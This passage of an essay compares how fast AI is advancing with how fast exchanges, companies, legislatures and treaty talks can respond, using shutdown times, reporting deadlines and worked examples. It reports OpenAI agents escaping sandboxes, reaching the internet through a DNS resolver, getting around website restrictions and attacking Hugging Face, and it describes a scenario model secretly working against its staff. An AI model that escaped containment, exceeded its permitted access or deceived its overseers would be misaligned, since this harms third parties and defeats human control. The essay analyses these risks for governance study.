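A financial market's circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. The best-known test of one came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began selling E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them in thirteen minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buyers became scarce, and the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below its opening level.

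At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that the pause began just as the contract reached its low for the day. Prices then recovered, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

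Nearly all of the thirteen and a half minutes passed before the software's trigger condition was met, so noticing took the longest. The exchange had already decided how to respond when it wrote the rule, so no time was spent on deciding.

The pause left some problems unsolved. FIA, a futures industry body, reported that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. Many individual shares kept falling after E-mini prices had turned, and the market-wide circuit breakers never tripped because the fall was too small. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

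Regulators took weeks to adopt a safeguard after the crash. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moves 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Regulators published their full findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) on 30 September, more than three months after approving the halt.

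OpenAI now has a comparable system for its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the delay occurs because each server saves its permission to run and waits a short time before checking it again. The system works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having built a stop button into an experiment. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, presents the company's wider safeguards.

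The 35 seconds cover only acting. Somebody, or some program, still has to notice a problem and give the order.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on a search task in an environment that was supposed to have no live internet connection. It found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

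TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Noticing the problem therefore took at most 18 of about 168 minutes. Staff may have spent part of the remaining time deciding whether the alert was serious, but a working shutdown would have removed most of the delay. If someone had ordered a shutdown as soon as the alert was acknowledged, and it had taken 35 seconds, the whole response would have taken less than 19 minutes.

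OpenAI said in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It dated the pause from 20 September and published the report on the 25th, so it made the decision within five days. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

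The company was much slower to notice an earlier escape. In July its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and used an internal software store to pass messages to each other and reach the internet. The store became unstable and went down on 4 July. Staff began treating this as a security incident the next day, but they did not understand what it meant. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, sixteen days after the store went down, that a swarm of its agents was attacking another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then moved to shut the swarm down and paused some training for two weeks.

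OpenAI improved its monitoring between the two incidents, and in September it noticed the problem in minutes rather than weeks. This is good evidence that a company can shorten its response time quickly. It is weaker evidence about a more dangerous escape, because the agent in September was trying to answer a research question and did not try to stop anyone from shutting it down.

### Deadlines for telling the government

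A government can't respond to an incident inside a company until it learns that the incident happened. Several recent laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they count the time from different moments.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | The company discovers the incident |
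| New York, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company learns that its model was involved |
| OpenAI's own policy | 6 business days, or 12 after a minor investigation | The company classes the case as ready to disclose or needing a minor investigation |

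Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes when California's reporting deadline starts to run, and Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) does the same for New York's. New York's deadline looks five times as strict, but a company that takes four weeks to determine that an incident occurred could still report on time on day 31. In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with their most powerful general-purpose models "without undue delay". A code that companies may sign to show they comply allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

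None of these deadlines covers the time a company takes to notice the incident, which can be the longest part of the delay. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September 2026, the earliest from October 2025. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

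The definitions also leave out some incidents. California's list of critical safety incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An agent that sends a few questions to a chatbot doesn't injure anyone, so the state might never receive a report of it, even though early signs like this would give the state the most time to respond.

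### How long the laws themselves took

California took about twenty months to decide on its current frontier AI law, SB 53, and another three months to put it into effect. Legislators introduced a stricter bill in February 2024. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the governor vetoed it that year. Legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

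New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). Companies then had nine months to prepare, so no one has to obey the law until more than a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing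 the first deadline to as late as December 2027 and the second to August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

With that postponement, the EU would spend about 39 months agreeing on the high-risk rules and 40 months, rather than the original 24, putting them into effect. The part of the law that began to apply in August 2025 changed what companies must do. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that leading developers must now have the kind of safety policy that OpenAI first adopted voluntarily.

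### Thirteen years in Geneva

International agreements usually take longer still. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they agreed to start drafting an international text on such weapons within two years, but did not settle whether it will be binding.

Autonomous weapons had been on the agenda from the start, so noticing the issue was not the difficulty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even if each country independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, there would be only about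 a 28 percent chance that all 128 would accept it.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Slowness is only part of the explanation, because some governments want to develop these weapons, and more time would not necessarily change that. When an institution takes thirteen years to decide, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it is slow or has chosen not to act.

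### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law call the gap between a technology and the rules for it the *pacing problem*. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, who co-edited a 2011 book on the problem, identified two causes. Many laws assume that technology will stay as it was when legislators wrote them, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

The EU AI Act fell behind the technology before it was finished. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a model that can write poems, computer code and medical advice has no single intended use. Legislators had to add separate rules for such models while still negotiating the rest.

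David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change has become hard. Early on, the slow part of a response is noticing the harm, while later it is acting on it. A government that waits for clear evidence may avoid a bad decision, but it may also have more trouble carrying out whatever it decides.

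The pacing problem is less severe if existing law already covers the harm. For example, courts can usually treat fraud committed with a new tool as fraud without waiting for new legislation. Some delay is also useful because it gives the people affected a chance to object and lawmakers a chance to find mistakes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a compromise in which governments adopt basic safeguards now and strengthen them repeatedly as AI improves. This would divide the decision into many small steps, but a legislature or regulator would still have to approve each one, and OpenAI would be among the companies regulated.

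### Why a prepared response is faster

Work that people finish before the first sign of danger doesn't count towards *R*. The exchange that halted E-mini trading needed years of experience and argument to arrive at its rule, but only a few seconds to apply it. People who improvise have to do all that work while the danger grows, and those who understand the problem are often too busy to explain it to those who have to decide.

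Institutions can also decide in advance what happens if nobody can reach a decision. Under the August rules set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In Geneva, by contrast, a government that is still unsure can prevent action by withholding its agreement.

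Such rules take up considerable computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a system checks 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have to investigate ten false alarms a day, and they may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

Plans also fail, as the automatic shutdown did in September, and they cover only what someone thought of in advance. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents happened because its controls were inadequate and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Under both explanations, OpenAI could have known roughly what to prepare for but thought it had more time.

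### What governments can do in an emergency

The early response to COVID-19 is strong evidence that governments can act much faster than they ordinarily make law, even on measures most people would have called politically impossible a year earlier. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and sealed off the city of eleven million people on 23 January. Italy found its first locally transmitted case around 20 February, closed off the worst-affected towns within days and locked down the whole country on 10 March. The British government introduced a 300-page emergency bill on 19 March, and it became law six days later.

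But the six days in Parliament understate how long Britain took to respond. The UK confirmed its first cases on 31 January and told people to stay at home on 23 March, 52 days later. The government spent nearly all of that time deciding what to do. If infections double every three days, each week of delay multiplies them about fivefold, so a response that was very quick for a government was still slow compared with the spread of the virus.

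Preparation helped here too. The British bill drew on a draft that officials had written for an influenza pandemic. Taiwan had set up a command centre after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day China reported the cluster. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, partly because it had a plan and partly because it is an island.

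These governments acted quickly after they had seen hospitals fill up, at home or on television. They also chose blunt measures, such as ordering people to stay at home, that needed no new technology and could be imposed in a day. A vaccine took longer because it had to be developed and tested. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the UK approved the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. That was a record, and it was possible only because researchers had worked on the underlying methods for years.

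### Which response would have to be fast enough

The response times in these examples range from 35 seconds to more than thirteen years, so "faster than people can respond" means a different speed for each kind of response. If a danger leaves one day between the first sign and the point of no return, an automatic shutdown has plenty of time, but a 15-day report would come too late. If it leaves three years, California could pass a law, but the EU might still be waiting for its rules to apply. Anyone who says that AI will progress too fast for people to respond has to specify which people, what they would have to do, and how much of it they could prepare beforehand.

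## When open but rapid progress outruns the response

On the pace reading, people see the danger coming but fail to stop it because the response time *R* is longer than *n* − *s*, the time from the first clear warning to the point of no return. Even a danger that takes ten years to develop can meet this condition if people need eleven years to respond.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability of the best AI systems doubles at regular intervals, and the first clear warning comes four doublings before the point of no return. If each doubling takes a time *d*, and the warning comes *k* doublings before that point, the window for correction is *k* × *d*, or 4*d* in this example. Assume also that passing a law takes 36 months, emergency government action takes 6 months, and the company can halt its work in 2 weeks.

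| Doubling time | Window if all four doublings are visible | Responses in time | Window if the first three are hidden | Responses in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48 months | Law, emergency action, company halt | 12 months | Emergency action, company halt |
| 3 months | 12 months | Emergency action, company halt | 3 months | Company halt |
| 1 month | 4 months | Company halt | 1 month | Company halt |
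| 1 week | About 1 month | Company halt | 1 week | None |

Hiding the first three of four doublings in capability cuts the time outsiders have to respond to a quarter, as would making progress four times as fast. If capability doubles every year and outsiders see only the last doubling, they have twelve months, the same as if everything were public and capability doubled every three months. But the remedies differ, because publishing the company's test results would add 36 months in the first case and nothing in the second.

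If nothing is hidden, dividing each response time by four gives the shortest doubling time at which that response still arrives in time. This is nine months for the law, about six weeks for emergency action, and three and a half days for the company halt.

Concealment takes away a larger share of the time to respond if progress is accelerating, because the early doublings take the longest. Suppose the four doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total. Someone who misses the first three has only 1.5 months left, a fifteenth of the time.

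Progress can be too fast for people to respond to without any sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. In Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. If legislators started work at the beginning of that period on a law that needed 36 months to take effect, it would take effect around the time AI could do all the jobs.

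### Unclear warnings and faster responses

Real warnings are often more ambiguous than the one in the example, which everyone recognises. Much of the redacted evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The size of the acceleration also depends on how it is measured. METR estimated an acceleration of about twofold from benchmark scores, whereas Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 through 2025.

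Waiting for a clearer sign leaves people less time to respond. If three doublings pass while experts argue about whether a warning is real, the effect is the same as if those doublings had been hidden. But if one warning in ten is genuine, a government that halts development at every warning will do so unnecessarily nine times out of ten, and companies may stop cooperating before the genuine one comes.

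People also disagree about warnings they have all seen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a warning to the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He accepts that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the heads of several rival companies took only hours to endorse Amodei's call to slow down. The head of the chip company Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax.

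AI could make the response faster as well. Let *h* be the part of a response that has to run at human speed, *a* the part that AI can speed up, and *g* the speed-up. Then

*R* = *h* + *a*/*g*

Suppose the 36-month law needs 6 months for hearings, consultations and votes, and 30 months for analysis and drafting. If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the law takes 9 months. But if AI also makes AI progress ten times as fast, a 48-month window shrinks to 4.8 months. Without AI speeding up either process, the law would have been a year early. Now it is more than four months late, and it would be late even if analysis and drafting were instant, because the hearings, consultations and votes alone take 6 months.

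In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison fits *h*, which is hard to reduce, but it fits *a* less well because governments could do a lot to shorten it.

### A century of change in ten years

In a Forethought paper that comes close to basing the case for AI risk on pace alone, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real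 negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, the danger comes from what doesn't speed up, such as human thought, conversation and learning, and the fixed schedules of institutions. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a US president's four-year term would cover forty years of technological change at the ordinary pace. They compare this to technology advancing at its ordinary pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

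They expect such a decade because, by their estimates, AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In March 2025 they estimated that companies could run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, because the systems became 10 times as efficient and available computing power grew 2.5-fold. If AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of effort at some date, and those trends hold for one more year, AI will contribute about 25 units for every unit from humans, raising total effort from 2 units to about 26.

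The argument supports its claim about effort better than its claim about results. Thirteen times the effort won't produce thirteen times the discoveries if ideas get harder to find or experiments take a fixed time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development and particle physics to speed up much less than mathematics. But their argument needs only a tenfold speed-up, averaged over a decade. In the worked example, that would cut a doubling time of 12 months to about five weeks, and emergency government action would come a little over a month too late.

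They claim that rapid progress makes good decisions harder, not that it is worse than progress at the usual pace. They therefore think people should make some decisions beforehand. For example, they suggest removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI, which would reduce *R* before anyone needs it to be lower.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from September 2026, makes a similar argument with newer evidence. Alan Chan is the lead author, and his co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of automated researchers.

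In August, Anthropic's AI systems reportedly did 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. That is almost five doublings in five months. The share doesn't measure capability, and it can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. Still, an official who checked the figure in March and planned to check again a year later would have missed most of the change.

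Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary. They expect the feedback from automation to overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard for AI, which is the point sceptics dispute. Their policy advice doesn't require certainty about this, because much of it is for measurements and plans that would take too long to prepare once an explosion had begun.

### Can a gradual takeoff give one project a decisive lead?

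Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had argued for this possibility even if progress is gradual and many projects take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, started from Paul Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument went as follows:

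1. During the industrial era, a thirty-year lead was sometimes enough to conquer the world. Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be enough.
3. A company could keep such a lead, because leaks, spying and pressure from investors would not speed up by anything like as much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

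He estimated at least a 30 percent chance of a decisive lead in such a future. In his version, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. The public knows they exist and that AI is advancing quickly, but not how far ahead the leader is. Rivals would have to catch up, or governments would have to step in, within months.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in step 3, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, and a company has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone starts producing ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would have to hoard 3,000.

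He uses the analogy of two cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one enters three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead, even though the distance between them grows. But if most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for discoveries that everyone can use, the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread.

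How reassuring this is depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If a company's own AI systems produce most of its new ideas and the company keeps them private, a three-month lead can remain three months while the gap in capability grows. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. He also came to think that a decisive lead was the wrong thing to focus on, since people might pass a point of no return even if no project is far ahead.

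### Who knows what in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems that do more and more of its research. The scenario's account of the crucial year shows how progress can be public while some capabilities stay secret.

| Date in the scenario | Event | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
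| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods | A small group at the company, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 matches the best human programmers at far greater speed, and the pace rises to four times normal | Mainly the company and some officials |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces human-level AI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 | Everyone |
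| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses people at AI research, and staff find evidence that it is working against them | The company |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower gives the evidence to the press | Everyone |

The public learns about Agent-3 four months after the company builds it. Because progress is running at four times the normal pace, the public is by then sixteen months of normal progress behind. By September, Agent-4 makes about a year's progress every week, so if a committee deliberates for one month, it falls more than four years behind.

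Secrecy therefore shortens the time people have to respond, but it isn't the final reason the response fails. By October, both the decision-makers and the public have seen the evidence against Agent-4. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives continues anyway, partly because a Chinese rival is only about two months behind, and people eventually die out. In the other, the committee slows down and people keep control. The committee has time in October to stop Agent-4, but not to find out whether stopping is necessary or to get China to stop as well.

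A scenario shows that events could unfold in a certain way, not that they are likely to. Its dates are also only one possibility. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, says that nobody connected with the scenario was more than 95 percent confident that AI would transform the world within twenty years. If the same sequence began in 2037, the months between its steps would matter just as much.

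### Reporting progress sooner

Reporting gives outsiders more time to respond if they would otherwise miss progress that has already happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such figures and to place auditors inside the companies. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. In "AI 2027", evaluators like these could have reported on Agent-3 in March.

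Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. With monthly doublings, the four-month window in the worked example could begin and end between two annual reviews. They recommend choosing triggers in advance, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Agreeing on triggers early also helps with ambiguous warnings, because people decide what counts as a warning before they know whose plans it will disrupt.

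Companies have a reason not to report first, since rivals read the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted this disadvantage when he published the company's figures in November and judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own figures within weeks, so one company's openness can encourage another's. But reporting can't slow progress, and if capability doubles every week, even complete openness leaves only a month to respond.

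### Speed limits

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right that safety researchers can use the time better today. But legislators could still have used extra time in 2023, because a law that takes 36 months to take effect would have done so in March 2026 if they had begun work in March 2023, whatever the models of 2023 could do.

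*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh notes that Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during those 14 days, which gives that work a small head start.

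In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of models lead to the point of no return. Delaying each one by 14 days would add 84 days, which in the worked example is enough for a company halt but not for emergency government action. Delays of 90 days would add almost eighteen months.

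A waiting period would matter more if cycles became much shorter. If six generations took a week each, adding a 14-day wait to each one would lengthen the total from six weeks to 18. A fixed wait also sets a minimum cycle time, which by Ord's condition rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. If each cycle made a company's AI 10 percent more able, a 14-day minimum would still let it become about 12 times as able in a year, while a 90-day minimum would limit the gain to 46 percent.

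Anthropic has also postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). His reason, Parekh reports, is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This also limits how much delay one company can achieve alone. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, the world's most capable system arrives six weeks later, but if it pauses for a year, a rival catches up after three months and the world gains only those three months. Häggström replies that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do.

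Pachocki proposes a limit based on capability, measured by *perplexity*. The better a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen, the lower its perplexity. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Unlike a 90-day wait, which could end before anyone is ready, this limit would last until companies reached the milestone.

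Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in the company's essay of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. He stresses that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into that stage, which has safety problems of its own.

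Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. When it ended, a company could apply all of them at once, so improvement that would have been steady and visible over a year might arrive in one large jump. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit because it would gain time even if faster progress followed, but they would prefer a version that also restricts the search for better methods.

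All these schemes need somebody to decide whether a company has kept to the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving this to the industry, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for the race to slow down. This is a good argument against voluntary limits, but not against limits in general. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to judge compliance, and Amodei himself is asking for legislation. But laws take time to pass, so voluntary limits may be the only ones available at first.

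### Stopping first and deciding later

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments monitor the riskiest AI research experiments and build, in advance, the means to shut them down. The worked example shows why this is valuable, because the company halt comes too late only in the last row of the table, and only if the first three doublings are hidden.

A halt can give slower responses more time, though it doesn't make a dangerous system safe. With monthly doublings, the law takes 36 months to pass but the window is only four months, so it comes 32 months too late. If the company stops after two weeks, legislators can still finish the law in time, provided the halt lasts almost three years. Every other company near the frontier would have to stop too, including those in other countries, and each would need good reason to believe that the others had not secretly restarted.

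Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since tried to work out how this might happen. In their plan "AI 2040", which he discusses on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China delay superintelligence by making their AI research highly transparent to each other. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to develop ways of verifying an international agreement before they need one. If engineers began inventing those methods only after the warning, each country would at first have to trust that its rivals had halted, with no way to check.

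## Whether visible progress gives enough chances to correct mistakes

A halt that covers every leading company in several countries would be hard to arrange, and some people think it is unnecessary. They expect AI to improve gradually and in public, so that its first failures are small. Developers would learn from each failure, and by the time AI could cause a catastrophe, they would have years of practice at preventing one.

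### The case for gradual progress

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" made this expectation measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so it would be obvious.

He reasoned that AI will be very powerful before it is incredibly powerful. An AI that can raise growth to 100 percent a year should come after one that can raise it to 50 percent, and he thought the gap would probably last years. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. The most dangerous systems would therefore arrive after AI had changed the world a great deal.

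A simple model shows how fast AI could spread and still pass Christiano's test. Suppose AI and people do the same kinds of work, people produce 1 unit a year, and AI produces *a* units, a figure that grows *g*-fold every year. Total output doubles within a year once

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier AI produced almost nothing, so total output has already roughly doubled, and the takeoff is slow by this test. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The economy has hardly grown by then, so the takeoff is fast. A comment on the discussion page for *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast*, apparently by Christiano, works through the tripling case. The commenter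 had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel said he thought the classic arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom relied on a sudden jump from AI with little influence to AI that could overpower everyone. If progress were gradual, people would probably meet milder versions of the same problems first, and would hesitate to deploy systems that kept going wrong. Garfinkel concluded that these arguments supported worry about AI less than many readers assumed, but he did not conclude that AI was safe.

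Hanson had made a related point in a 2017 blog post, "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now". He argued that if a single system might go from weak to all-powerful in days, only work finished beforehand can help. Otherwise, he thought most of the work should wait until engineers know what the systems look like and how they fail. An attempt in 1900 to prevent computer viruses, for example, would have achieved very little.

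Researchers can now study capable, general models directly, so the lack of such models is mostly no longer a reason to wait, even for people who never believed in rapid self-improvement. Waiting is also risky if the remedy takes years to build.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress a different delay in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a capability, building products that use it, and organisations adopting those products, which takes much longer. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working routines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes would do serious harm. They argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would therefore fail at small jobs long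 before anyone trusted it with a large one.

This account is convincing for hospitals, but it fits the AI companies themselves less well. Anthropic's AI systems reportedly took over about a quarter of the company's research within months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could do so without Hugging Face adopting them first.

Gradual progress would also help defenders. In the discussion under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, says he expects AI to match a top human hacker first, then a top team, and then the best government agencies, while people use AI assistance throughout. If he is right, an AI that could have taken over the world of 2025 might stand no chance against the defences in place by the time someone builds it. The point of no return would then come later as defences improved.

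This helps less if the defenders' AI has the same faults as the attacker. If two monitoring systems each miss 10 percent of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. But if the same training makes both systems miss the same attacks, 10 percent still get through, as they would with one monitor.

### What has to work the first time

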